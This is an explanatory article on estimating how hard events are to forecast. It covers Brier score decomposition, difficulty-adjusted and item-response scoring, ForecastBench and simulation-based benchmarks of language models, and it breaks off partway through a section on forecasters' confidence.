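# Estimating in advance which events are hard to forecast

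## What makes an event hard to forecast?

In forecasting research, an event's difficulty is the expected error of a forecast of it. Some events are easy for almost everyone to forecast. In the late 1980s, it took no special knowledge to see that Pakistan was more likely than Iceland to acquire nuclear weapons. Almost no one can forecast others, such as who will be president of the United States in 25 years. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues use examples like these to mark the two ends of a "Goldilocks zone", the range of questions that are hard enough to require skill but easy enough for skill to improve the forecast.

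Knowing in advance how hard a question is to forecast would be useful. A weather service could warn that this week's forecast deserves less trust than usual, and an intelligence agency could put more analysts on its harder cases. Difficulty also matters for judging forecasters, because someone who answers only easy questions will get good scores without much skill. But "hard" has more than one meaning, and evidence that everyone will do badly on a question may not help us judge whether a particular forecaster is worth listening to on it.

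### Scoring a probability forecast

Most research uses probability forecasts, where the forecaster states a number between 0 and 1 instead of a plain yes or no. These are usually scored with the Brier score, which goes back to *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

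Some authors add up the squared differences for every possible outcome, including the event not happening. *Calibration in Context* (2026) defines the score this way. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* also describes a sum of squared deviations as the measure used in the tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran between 2011 and 2015. For a yes-or-no question, the sum over both outcomes is twice the single squared difference, so a constant 50% forecast scores 0.5 on one scale and 0.25 on the other. Anyone comparing figures from different studies needs to check which scale each one uses.

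An average Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate the events that happen from the ones that don't. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, measured both in 1,514 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts had made over about six years. The mean Brier score was 0.074. A forecaster who gave every event the set's overall frequency of occurrence would have scored 0.240. The analysts' discrimination lowered that score by 0.182, and their imperfect calibration raised it by 0.016.

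Perfectly calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example with two equally common kinds of case, one with a 90% chance of the event and the other with a 10% chance. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, since the event happens half the time, but these forecasts don't help distinguish the two kinds.

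### Irreducible and excess error

Suppose an event has a true probability q and a forecaster gives it the probability f. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − f)². With probability 1 − q it does not happen and the score is f². The expected score is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = f² − 2fq + q = (f − q)² + q(1 − q),

where the last step only adds and subtracts q².

The term q(1 − q) is the irreducible error. It does not contain f, so it remains even when the forecaster knows the true probability. It peaks at 0.25 when q is 0.5 and falls to 0 as q approaches 0 or 1. The term (f − q)² is the excess error, which comes from forecasting something other than the true probability. It is zero only when f equals q, so a forecaster who wants the lowest expected score does best to state the probability they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

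A forecast of 50% for a fair coin has zero excess error and an irreducible error of 0.5 × 0.5, so its expected score is 0.25, the best anyone could achieve. If an event has a 2% chance of happening and a forecaster says 20%, the irreducible error is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, the excess error is 0.18² = 0.0324, and the expected score is 0.052. This score is almost five times better than the coin forecaster's, even though the second forecaster overstated the risk tenfold and the coin forecaster made no mistake.

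The same reversal appears in more realistic data. In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2025) simulated medical predictions from a US health survey in which 26.3% of people smoked and 7% had osteoporosis. Forecasts of smoking that equalled each person's true probability had a median Brier score of 0.168, while forecasts of osteoporosis that were 10 percentage points too high scored better, at 0.064. Comparing only sets of events with the same overall frequency doesn't fix this, because two sets can both happen half the time and still differ in how far the individual probabilities are from 50%. Hoessly also notes that missing the true probability by 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the expected score, whereas a rise in the true probability from 10% to 20% adds 0.07 even when both forecasts are exactly right.

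Squared error also penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. If an event has a 10% chance, a forecast of 0% has an expected score of 0.1, which is better than the 0.1125 for a forecast of 25%, though most people would prefer the 25% forecast. A rare disaster therefore counts as easy to forecast on this measure, however serious its consequences.

Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, a commentary on Mandel and Barnes, write that a good Brier score is much easier to get in Phoenix, where the weather varies little, than in St. Louis, where it varies a lot. (FiveThirtyEight ranked only Los Angeles, San Diego and Honolulu ahead of Phoenix among US cities for predictable weather, according to KJZZ's *Phoenix Weather Among Most Predictable In US* (2016).) If it rains on 5% of days in one city and 30% in another, forecasters who always give their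 own city's frequency will score about 0.05 and 0.21, even though they are equally skilled.

Tetlock and Mellers compared the Canadian forecasts, which accounted for 76% of the variance in outcomes, with those of the best forecasters in Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, which accounted for about 20%. But 96% of the Canadian forecasts looked less than a year ahead, while the experts had done worst on questions that often looked five years or more ahead. Nobody can tell from the raw scores how much of the gap is due to skill, so researchers have devised scores that adjust for difficulty.

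### Three meanings of "hard"

The formula takes the true probability as given, which causes much of the confusion about difficulty. An event may be uncertain in itself, or it may be hard to forecast from the information forecasters have. It may also be hard for one forecaster even though a rival does well, or a baseline does, such as a forecast of "no change" or the historical frequency.

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, contrast the roll of a die with the return of a comet. Even the best possible forecast of the die is only a probability, and more data will not reduce the error. Some of the clearest evidence that social events can resemble the die comes from running the same event more than once. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes an online experiment in which Salganik and colleagues ran a cultural market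 in several parallel "worlds". The final rankings differed greatly between worlds, as people responded to each other's choices.

Most hard questions combine randomness with missing information. In Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's example, a forecaster who can't tell which of two kinds of case is at hand has an expected score of 0.25 and might reasonably take the event for a coin toss. One who can tell will say 90% or 10% and have an expected score of 0.09. The difference of 0.16 comes entirely from lacking one fact. Their paper extends this split to facts that nobody has recorded, and how much error counts as irreducible depends on how much information one considers. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) goes further and argues that nobody can know the limit on accuracy, because nobody can say what data people will one day be able to collect. On this view, a researcher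 may say that an outcome is hard to predict with present data and methods, but should hesitate to call it unpredictable.

Martin and colleagues are more willing to say that prediction has a limit. They tried to predict the size of retweet cascades, the chains in which Twitter users pass a post along, using unusually rich data on users, content and past success. Their best models explained less than half of the variance. In simulations, a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the system could predict much better, but even small errors in judging the quality of what was spreading made the predictions worse. These results are a decent reason to expect a limit in practice, but they do not show where it would be with data that Twitter researchers lacked in 2016, so Yan and Rahal's caution still applies there.

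Judging how hard questions are for a particular forecaster requires comparing its score with those of other forecasts. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, took 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and gave six language models, released in 2024 and 2025, only the text of each question. On questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onward, forecasting the overall rate of "yes" every time scored 0.216, where lower scores are better. Anthropic's four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. The smaller of two Qwen models scored 0.234, which is better than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast on every question would score, but worse than forecasting the overall rate.

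The hardest topics also differed between models. On the same 34 geopolitical questions, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229, its worst result on any topic. Luck may have widened the gap on so few questions, but the irreducible error was the same for both models because the events were identical. Human expertise also helps more on some topics than others. In the long-range forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues collected in 1988 and 1997, specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders.

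The coin and the 2% event show how much these meanings can differ. A difficulty score, which is any number that ranks cases by expected error, should rank the coin well above the rare event. But on the coin, a baseline of 50% does exactly as well as the forecaster, so it doesn't matter which one is used. On the rare event, which has the lower expected error, using the forecaster is worse than using the baseline, because the forecaster scores 0.052 and a baseline that states a historical frequency of 2% scores 0.0196.

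### Why one surprise proves little

Nobody can infer the true probability of a one-time event from its outcome. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) illustrates this with rain. Every day might have a 50% chance of rain, or the rainy days might have been picked at random in advance, so that rain is certain on those days and impossible on the rest. The record of wet and dry days looks the same either way, but the irreducible error is 0.25 in the first case and zero in the second.

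The natural remedy is to use the frequency among similar events, but that requires deciding what counts as similar. The estimated chance that a woman dies within the year may depend on whether she is grouped with people who share her age, her blood pressure or her job. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *On Individual Risk* (2014) examines nine conceptions of probability to work out what one person's risk could mean. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem is not a real problem, because people construct probabilities rather than find them.

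Researchers can measure how often events happen in a large group and compare two models' squared errors on the same cases. Roth and colleagues show that when two models disagree substantially on many cases, researchers can use the disagreement to find a large group on which data will refute at least one of them. This improves the models, but it does not settle the probability of any single event.

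In the 2016 US presidential election, for example, one forecaster, writing later for the Center for Politics, had given Hillary Clinton a 98% chance of winning. Donald Trump's victory gave that forecast a Brier score of 0.96. If 98% was right, the question was easy and had an unlikely outcome, which happens for one such question in fifty. If Clinton's true chance was 70%, the question was hard, with an irreducible error of 0.21, and the forecast was also poor, with an excess error of 0.078. Trump's win is fifteen times more likely if Clinton's chance was 70% than if it was 98%, which is a reason to suspect the forecast. But because this is only one observation, someone who started out confident in the 98% could reasonably remain unsure.

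More observations help distinguish skill from luck, but slowly. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) estimated how long a skilled forecaster would need to outperform a pundit who guesses at random. They generously assumed that elections are independent and skill is constant. A forecaster who calls 75% of elections correctly has only a 37.5% chance of being ahead after one election, and needs 24 elections, or 96 years, for that chance to exceed 95%. State results add less evidence than the same number of independent elections would, because forecasters tend to get many states wrong together.

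### Difficulty before and after the outcome

An uneventful outcome can mislead people about how hard a question was to forecast, just as a surprise can. Tetlock and Mellers ask the reader to imagine a question on whether Chinese and Japanese forces will have a fatal clash in the East China Sea by some date. The date passes without a clash, and a rater marks the question as easy. But the two powers may have been so close to fighting that one nervous junior officer could have started it, in which case the forecasters who gave higher probabilities were not foolish.

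In Mandel and Barnes's Canadian study, subject-matter experts sorted the forecasts into easier and harder ones. The analysts discriminated better on the easier ones, scoring 0.966 against 0.913 on a scale where 0.5 is no discrimination and 1 is perfect. But the experts rated difficulty in retrospect, which was part of Tetlock and Mellers's complaint about the study. People who know how a matter turned out tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was, so part of the difference may come from the raters' hindsight. Tetlock and Mellers would have raters judge difficulty beforehand, though they admit that this is also very hard, since it asks people "to predict unpredictability".

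Researchers can calculate afterwards how hard an event was to forecast from the errors people made. This helps them compare forecasters who faced different questions, but it cannot identify hard events in advance. To do that, a difficulty score must use only information available before the outcome, and the date of that information matters too. Opening-weekend takings are a strong guide to a film's total, so someone who waits for them is answering an easier question than someone who forecasts before the release. Martin and colleagues distinguish such "peeking" strategies from forecasts made before the process begins, and a fair test of a difficulty score has to do the same.

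### Declining to forecast

A forecaster who can spot hard cases in advance may decline to forecast them, which is called abstention. In machine learning, selective prediction uses one rule to produce a forecast and another to decide whether to issue it. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases that get a forecast, and risk, or selective risk, as the average error on those cases alone. The deciding rule usually compares a confidence number with a threshold. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and is meant to lower risk as well. Plotting selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes gives a risk–coverage curve. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) points out that an expert can take over the cases where the forecast is withheld. The choice of threshold depends on how harmful errors and withheld forecasts are.

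If half the questions in a set are fair coin flips and the other half are events with a 2% chance of happening, a forecaster who assigns 50% to the coin flips and 20% to the rest has an average expected error of 0.151. Abstaining on the coin flips halves coverage and lowers selective risk to 0.052, but the historical frequency would have done better than the forecaster on every remaining question.

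## How is a question's difficulty separated from a forecaster's skill?

Suppose forecaster A answers eight easy questions with a mean Brier score of 0.05 and two hard ones with a mean of 0.22. Forecaster B answers two easy questions, averaging 0.04, and eight hard ones, averaging 0.20. B is better on both kinds of question, but A's overall average is 0.084 and B's is 0.168, so ranking them by average score puts A first, an example of Simpson's paradox.

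Differences between questions can easily affect forecasting scores much more than differences between forecasters do. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) compared several AI forecasting systems and found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in performance.

### Relative scores

The simplest way to separate difficulty from skill is to compare forecasters only on questions they all answered. Murphy subtracts one system's score from another's on each question, so that the question's difficulty cancels out. This approach often leaves too few questions to compare. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, point out that the set of questions everyone has answered shrinks as more forecasters join. A financial analyst who follows car makers and one who follows telecoms companies may have no questions in common.

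A relative score compares each forecast with other people's forecasts of the same event. The simplest version is the forecaster's Brier score minus the average score on that question. If the average forecaster scores 0.06 on the easy questions and 0.24 on the hard ones, A beats the average by 0.01 and 0.02, and B beats it by 0.02 and 0.04. Averaged over the ten questions each forecaster answered, A's relative score is −0.012 and B's is −0.036. Lower is better, so B now ranks first.

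There are several variants. A standardized Brier score also divides by the spread of scores on the question. The forecasting platform Metaculus uses a logarithmic version, the peer score, which Murphy gives as

100 × (ln p − ln g),

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened and g is the geometric mean of the probabilities other forecasters gave it. Someone who said 97% when the others said 95% earns about 2 points, and someone who said 80% when they said 60% earns about 29. Questions with more than two possible outcomes need a further correction, which a working paper called *Fair Skill Brier Score* proposes. Spreading probability equally over two outcomes gives a Brier score of 0.5 when the squared errors for all outcomes are added up, but spreading it over five gives 0.8.

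Relative scores depend on who else answered, so a good forecaster will look less skilled among experts than among beginners. To correct for this, researchers have to estimate question difficulty and forecaster skill together.

### The difficulty-adjusted Brier score

One way to do so is to treat each score as a sum of two parts:

b_ij = α_i + γ_j + e_ij.

Here b_ij is forecaster i's Brier score on question j, α_i is an effect for the forecaster, γ_j is an effect for the question, and e_ij is whatever is left over. Economists call this a two-way fixed effects model. A regression on all the scores estimates both sets of effects at once, and the forecasters who answered questions from several sets link those sets together. The difficulty-adjusted Brier score is then

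b_ij − γ_j + γ̄,

where γ̄ is the average difficulty of the whole pool of questions. Adding it back puts the result on the familiar scale, on which a constant 50% scores 0.25 over the whole pool. If the pool in the example is half easy and half hard, with question effects equal to the average forecaster's scores, γ̄ is 0.15.

| | Mean Brier score | Relative score | Difficulty-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
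| A | 0.084 | −0.012 | 0.138 |
| B | 0.168 | −0.036 | 0.114 |

ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute runs to compare language models with human forecasters, uses this kind of adjustment. Each round has 500 questions, half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and half generated automatically from data series such as share prices. The benchmark started with ordinary Brier scores, which worked while everyone answered the same questions. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain that the institute changed the method once new models began to face different questions from old ones.

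The institute uses the two-way model to estimate the difficulty of questions generated from data. For market questions, it uses the squared error of the market price. If the market gave an event an 80% chance and it did not happen, the question's difficulty is 0.64. A forecaster who said 60% has a raw score of 0.36, which is 0.28 better than the market's.

In March 2026 the institute began to report results as a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the mean adjusted Brier score. Always forecasting 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first wrote that the index was strictly proper, then corrected this because the square root can reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. That incentive is already very small with ten independent questions, and ForecastBench scores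 each model on hundreds.

In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) gives the most detailed outside account of the scoring, based on recomputing the market scores in August 2026. The main leaderboard still took a market question's difficulty from the market price on the day forecasts were due. A forecaster who submitted exactly that price would have an adjusted score of zero on every question before the average is added back. The market half of the leaderboard therefore measures how much a forecaster improves on the market price, which is a strong baseline. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions to test, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was demonstrably better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

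The average difficulty γ̄ also changes as more questions resolve, which moves the published index even when a forecaster's record does not change. The institute's superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier tournaments, made their forecasts once, in July 2024. On the 57 market questions that had resolved, their raw score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Their market index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although they made no new forecasts, because the pool of questions had become harder and the same advantage over the market produced a lower index.

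The adjustment also assumes that a forecaster's advantage is the same on every question, but in the example above B beats the average by 0.02 on easy questions and 0.04 on hard ones. If B had answered A's mix of questions, B's relative score would have been −0.024 instead of −0.036, with no change in skill. Someone who knew where their advantage was largest could still improve their relative score by choosing those questions.

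Dominus found signs of this in the live data. When the market's squared error was 0.1 higher, the average entrant's was only about 0.067 higher, so entrants did better relative to the market on questions where the market's error was larger. Some of that is luck. Suppose a market correctly gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and nine happen. A timid forecaster who says 70% every time has a squared error 0.32 lower than the market's on the event that doesn't happen, and 0.08 higher on each of the others. That forecaster is worse overall but looks better on the one question that counts as hard when difficulty is measured by the market's error.

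To avoid this problem, Dominus also sorted the questions by how close the market price was to 50%, which anyone could have seen beforehand. Relative to the market, the average entrant still did best on the questions priced closest to 50%. The gap between those questions and the ones priced furthest from 50% was 0.035, about twice the superforecasters' margin over the market. But the gap was only 0.013 among the 90 strongest entries, and correcting the superforecasters' score for their mix of questions barely changed that score, from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

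A more basic limit is that some forecasters have few or no questions in common. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, shared no questions with the superforecasters, so the two could be compared only through other models that had answered some questions from each set. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* makes the same objection to the leaderboard's AI comparisons in general. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound, because comparing the adjusted scores of two forecasters who answered none of the same questions is only as reliable as the model that connects them.

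### Item response models

Psychologists faced a similar problem long before forecasting tournaments existed, because students who sit different exams still have to be compared. Their solution, item response theory, estimates the ability of the students and the properties of the questions from the same set of answers. The simplest version is the Rasch model, in which the probability p_ij that person i answers question j correctly follows

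ln[p_ij / (1 − p_ij)] = θ_i − δ_j,

where θ_i is the person's ability and δ_j is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the person has an even chance.

A common extension adds a second property of the question:

p_ij = 1 / (1 + exp[−a_j(θ_i − b_j)]).

Here b_j is the difficulty and a_j is what psychologists call discrimination, or how sharply the question separates able people from less able ones. This discrimination is a property of a question, unlike the discrimination of a set of forecasts. Take a question with b = 0 and two people with abilities of 1 and −1. If a is 3, their chances of answering correctly are 95% and 5%. If a is 0.3, their chances are 57% and 43%, so the answer is only weak evidence of which of them is more able.

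Exam answers are right or wrong, whereas forecasts are probabilities, so the model needs some adapting. In 2016, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, took the probability each person gave to the outcome that occurred and stretched it from the 0-to-1 scale onto an unlimited one. They then modelled the result as

y_ij = b0_j + (b1_j − b0_j) exp(−b2 t_ij) + λ_j θ_i + e_ij.

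The forecast was made t_ij days before the question closed. The term b0_j is how easy the question is far in advance, b1_j is how easy it is at the end, and b2 sets how quickly its easiness changes from one to the other. The term λ_j is how much ability helps on that question.

They fitted the model to data from the Good Judgment Project, the team that won the IARPA forecasting tournament. To limit missing answers, they used 241 people who had forecast nearly all of 133 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2013. They hid 30% of the forecasts and tried to predict them. The question's identity alone explained about 15% of the variance, and the forecaster's identity alone explained about 5%. The full model, which also included when each forecast was made, explained 43%.

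A single difficulty number can't show how a question's difficulty changes as its deadline approaches. All but one of the questions became easier, but at different rates, so a question that was the hardest of three with 80 days left was no longer the hardest with 30.

Merkle and colleagues also tested how well ten forecasts reveal a person's ability by comparing estimates from those ten with estimates from 66 others. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.73 using the item response model, 0.59 using standardized Brier scores and 0.48 using plain Brier scores. The three methods ranked in the same order in all twenty random splits. This is evidence that the model's estimates are stable, but weaker evidence that they measure ability, because the test compared each method only with itself.

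There is some reason to doubt the model's ranking of skill. The person with the best average Brier score avoided confident mistakes, while the person the model ranked highest often gave probabilities of 0 or 1 and was usually right. The model penalizes confident mistakes only lightly, and Merkle and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't a proper scoring rule. The forecasters had been told they would be judged on Brier scores, so the model's ranking used a different standard from the one they were given.

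Bo and colleagues built a version around the Brier score itself. They rounded every forecast to one of six values from 0% to 100%, so that a forecast could earn only a few possible scores s, from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst. Leaving aside a correction that is the same for every question, the probability of earning a given score is proportional to

exp[a_j(1 − s)(θ_i − b_j)].

With this formula, the estimate of a person's ability depends on a sum of their Brier scores, each weighted by the question's discrimination, a_j. A question on which good and bad forecasters do about equally well has little effect on the estimate.

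They fitted this to the same 241 people, using 157 questions, then used it to predict how 130 of them would score in the tournament's fourth year. The new ability estimates explained 39% of the variance in fourth-year Brier scores, earlier Brier scores explained 37%, and the estimates from the 2016 model explained 7%. All three together explained 42%. The more elaborate method was slightly better here than a plain average of earlier scores, while the 2016 model predicted later accuracy poorly even though it had fitted the forecasts well.

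The gain over plain Brier scores was perhaps small because these people had answered nearly all the same questions in the earlier years, so their averages were already close to comparable. An item response model should help more when forecasters answer different questions. In simulations with 80% of the forecasts missing, and missing more often for some levels of ability than others, the estimates of ability still correlated at 0.85 with the true values, and the estimates of difficulty at 0.61. However, Bo and colleagues generated those forecasts from their own model, which real forecasters may not follow.

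Questions with high average Brier scores tended to have low discrimination, so the hardest ones did little to distinguish skilled forecasters from unskilled ones. The model fitted 22 of the 157 questions poorly. Thirteen of those 22 had ended in a change from the status quo, compared with 19 of the other 135. Both good and bad forecasters seem to have missed surprising changes.

An intelligence agency can't directly use these estimates to decide which new questions need its best people, because they are available only after the questions resolve. The market's squared error and a question effect estimated from Brier scores both require the outcome, and an item response model also requires a large number of forecasts. The pattern that Bo and colleagues found can likewise be applied only afterwards, since nobody can sort new questions by whether they will end in a change.

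Exam boards can estimate a question's difficulty by trying it on one group of students before using it with another. Merkle and colleagues note that a forecasting question can't be reused this way once its answer is known. They suggest adding features of the questions to the model so that it estimates the difficulty of a type of question rather than of a single question. The estimate could then apply to a new question of that type, if its features were known from the start.

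The only outside check on the model's difficulty estimates suggests that difficulty is hard to estimate. Two subject-matter experts rated how surprising each outcome would have been to an informed observer when the question was written. Although the experts already knew the outcomes when they gave their ratings, those ratings correlated at only −0.09 with the model's estimates of how easy the questions were.

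### Do forecasters choose easy questions?

Participants in the Good Judgment Project could choose their questions, and they answered about 55 a year on average. Bo and colleagues consider it safe to assume that people choose strategically, preferring subjects they know and events that look predictable. If good forecasters do this more than bad ones, their average scores will exaggerate their skill. This pattern would also undermine models that treat missing answers as random.

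Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, extended their earlier model to include people's choices of which questions to answer. These choices were related to ability, as good forecasters tended to answer more questions than bad ones. This does not establish that good forecasters choose easier questions. Answering more could even worsen their raw average score, if others avoided the additional questions because they were hard.

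Benchmarks usually penalize skipped questions. ForecastBench requires models to answer 95% of the questions and fills in missing forecasts at 50%, so a model scores 0.25 on each question it skips, before any adjustment.

Difficulty is harder to separate from skill for intelligence analysts, because their topics come from their work and no one else forecasts the same events. Critics of Mandel and Barnes's 2014 study had suggested that the Canadian analysts did well because their topics were easy. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), by the same two researchers, revisited the issue with a larger set of 3,622 forecasts extracted from intelligence reports. In 2,013 of them, the analyst had used a phrase such as "likely" that could be translated into a number.

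Mandel and Barnes tested in two ways whether easy questions explained the analysts' good results. They first looked at key judgments, the conclusions that carry the most authority in an intelligence report, and found that the analysts forecast these as well as everything else. They then looked at nearly certain forecasts, those at 5% or less or at 95% or more, reasoning that analysts are most certain when a question is easy. If easy questions had produced the good results, these forecasts should have discriminated best, but they discriminated less well than the others, and their calibration was no different.

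This counts against the idea that a mass of obvious forecasts inflated the analysts' results, but it doesn't settle how hard the topics were. A key judgment may be important without being difficult, and an analyst's certainty is an imperfect guide to how easy a question is. No second group forecast the same questions, so a relative score isn't possible, and topics that were all moderately easy could pass both tests.

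The other 1,609 forecasts, 44% of the total, were too vaguely worded to translate. Leaving them out might make the analysts look more accurate than they were, because they could have been vague precisely when they were unsure. Mandel and Barnes therefore repeated the analysis with these forecasts set to 50%, a rule they call "cautious ignorance". The analysts still did much better than various guessing strategies.

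If the clear forecasts had the mean score of 0.074 from the 2014 study, treating each vague forecast as 50%, which scores 0.25, would roughly double the overall mean to about 0.15. This is a reasonable way to score an analyst who has said nothing definite. It may still be generous, because a reader could take a vague sentence as a confident forecast in the wrong direction.

### True probabilities from simulated worlds

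All of these methods infer difficulty from errors, but an error on a real event mixes an irreducible part with the forecaster's excess error. Separating the two would require running the same event many times. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) do this with computer simulations in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They run a simulated world to some point, save it, and write a text report on its history and current state. A language model reads the report and forecasts what will happen next. The researchers then restart the saved world 1,000 times with different random numbers. If an event occurs in 120 of the 1,000 replays, its true probability q is about 12%.

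Once replays have provided an estimate of the event's probability, q, a forecast f can be scored by its excess error alone, (f − q)². The estimate's standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points, which is small compared with the models' errors.

Lee and colleagues gave 24 language models questions about worlds generated by three simulations. Micropolis is an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity, and they ran it without a player. FreeCiv is a strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilizations compete, and Starsim simulates an epidemic. The baseline for yes-or-no questions was the average probability of the same kind of event in other worlds of the same simulation.

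FreeCiv was by far the hardest for the models. None of the 24 beat the baseline there on events with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, while 17 did in Micropolis. The models' excess error in FreeCiv averaged 0.141, equivalent to missing the true probability by about 38 percentage points every time. The best model's excess error was 0.103, and the baseline's was 0.074.

The models did even worse, compared with the baseline, when asked for quantities such as the number of cities a civilization would capture. The best model's normalized error was 0.402, while assuming the changes seen in other games gave an error of 0.070. The reports stopped at turn 60, before most of the growth and conquest began, so a model given only the report had little evidence of what was coming. Errors were more than twice as large for turn 210 as for turn 90.

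Lee and colleagues also told the models one true fact about the turns after the report and asked them to revise their forecasts. Revising did the most harm when the fact concerned the quantity being forecast, for instance when a model forecast a civilization's number of cities after learning that the civilization had lost three. Revising raised the excess error by 0.053 on average on these questions, and lowered it by 0.006 on the rest. When the fact mattered, the models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

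These comparisons show where the models had room to improve, which differs from where their total error was largest. Some of that improvement may not have been possible, because the replays start from the complete saved world while the models see only a summary report. Even an ideal reader of the report would have some excess error. Lee and colleagues checked how much this mattered in the epidemic simulation. A standard set of epidemic equations, using only the report, beat 17 of the 24 models, so most of the models could have done better with the information they had.

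Researchers who know the true probabilities may be tempted to use them to choose the questions. For FreeCiv, Lee and colleagues drew 750 questions spread evenly over true probabilities from 5% to 95%. On that set, every model did worse than a forecaster who always says 50%. They had also drawn questions with more extreme probabilities, and when they included these, for a total of 1,100, nine models beat the constant 50% forecast.

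Choosing questions this way can penalize a good forecaster. Suppose, for example, that when a certain kind of report appears, the event has a 2% chance in nine worlds out of ten and a 50% chance in the tenth, but the report doesn't show which case applies. The best possible forecast is the average, 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%. Over all such worlds, this forecast has an average excess error of 0.021, while a constant forecast of 50% has ten times as much, 0.21.

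If we keep only the questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, every remaining event has a 50% chance. The constant 50% forecast then has no excess error, while the forecaster who made the best use of the report has 0.19. Keeping only the rare events instead favours a forecaster who always gives a very low probability. Lee and colleagues warn that a constant 5% forecast has an unfair advantage on their rare events, just as a constant 50% forecast has on the middle range.

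This only partly explains the models' poor results in FreeCiv. The baseline used averages from all the eligible questions, with no information about which would fall in the middle range, yet it beat every model there. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.47 with the true probabilities, while no model's exceeded 0.27.

The same distortion arises when people choose questions by their outcomes. Looking only at disasters that happened makes a forecaster who always predicts disaster look wise. Choosing questions by what forecasters could see at the time avoids this distortion. In the example, 6.8% is still the best forecast across all the worlds with that kind of report. A fair test on hard questions therefore requires choosing them by a difficulty score that was available in advance.

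## Do people know which of their forecasts will be wrong?

The easiest difficulty score to obtain before an outcome is known is the forecaster's own confidence. Someone who gives an event a 55% chance thinks they are much more likely to be wrong than someone who gives it 95%.

Whether a forecaster's confidence is a good guide to which forecasts will be wrong depends on two abilities that are easy to confuse: matching average confidence to average accuracy, and ranking one's own forecasts from safest to riskiest. Suppose three forecasters each answer 20 yes-or-no questions and get 14 right. Their confidence is the probability they give to the answer they think more likely.

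| Forecaster | First ten questions | Other ten questions | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | says 70%, gets 7 right | says 70%, gets 7 right | 70% |
| D | says 90%, gets 9 right | says 50%, gets 5 right | 70% |
| E | says 99%, gets 9 right | says 81%, gets 5 right | 90% |

C's confidence matches C's accuracy exactly, but it doesn't show which six answers will be wrong. If C withdrew ten answers, about 30% of the rest would still be wrong. D has the same average confidence and accuracy, but can cut the error rate to 10% by withdrawing the ten less confident answers. E is 20 points overconfident but can still make the same cut.

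Overconfidence is also easier to correct than a poor ranking. Anyone who has seen enough of E's record can read E's 99% as 90% and 81% as 50%, which turns E's forecasts into D's, but no such adjustment would improve C's.

### Confidence in the Good Judgment Project

*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) covers 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 members of the Good Judgment Project made over three years. The researchers measured confidence as the probability a person gave to the outcome they thought most likely, then checked how often that outcome occurred. The 344 questions were meant to be hard, so IARPA had tried to leave out events with less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening.

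On average, the forecasters were 65.4% confident and were right 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by 2.1 percentage points, though the figure in the paper's abstract is 3%. Both figures are small compared with earlier findings. A review of earlier studies, few of which involved forecasts, had found an average of 9 points, and the political experts in Tetlock's earlier research were overconfident by about 12.

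Moore and colleagues also randomly assigned people to four groups and compared the groups. Some forecasters first took an hour of online training, which warned them about overconfidence and encouraged them to consider how often similar events had happened in the past. Some worked alone, while others belonged to online teams of about 15 people who shared forecasts and criticized each other's reasons.

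| Group | Average confidence | Right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
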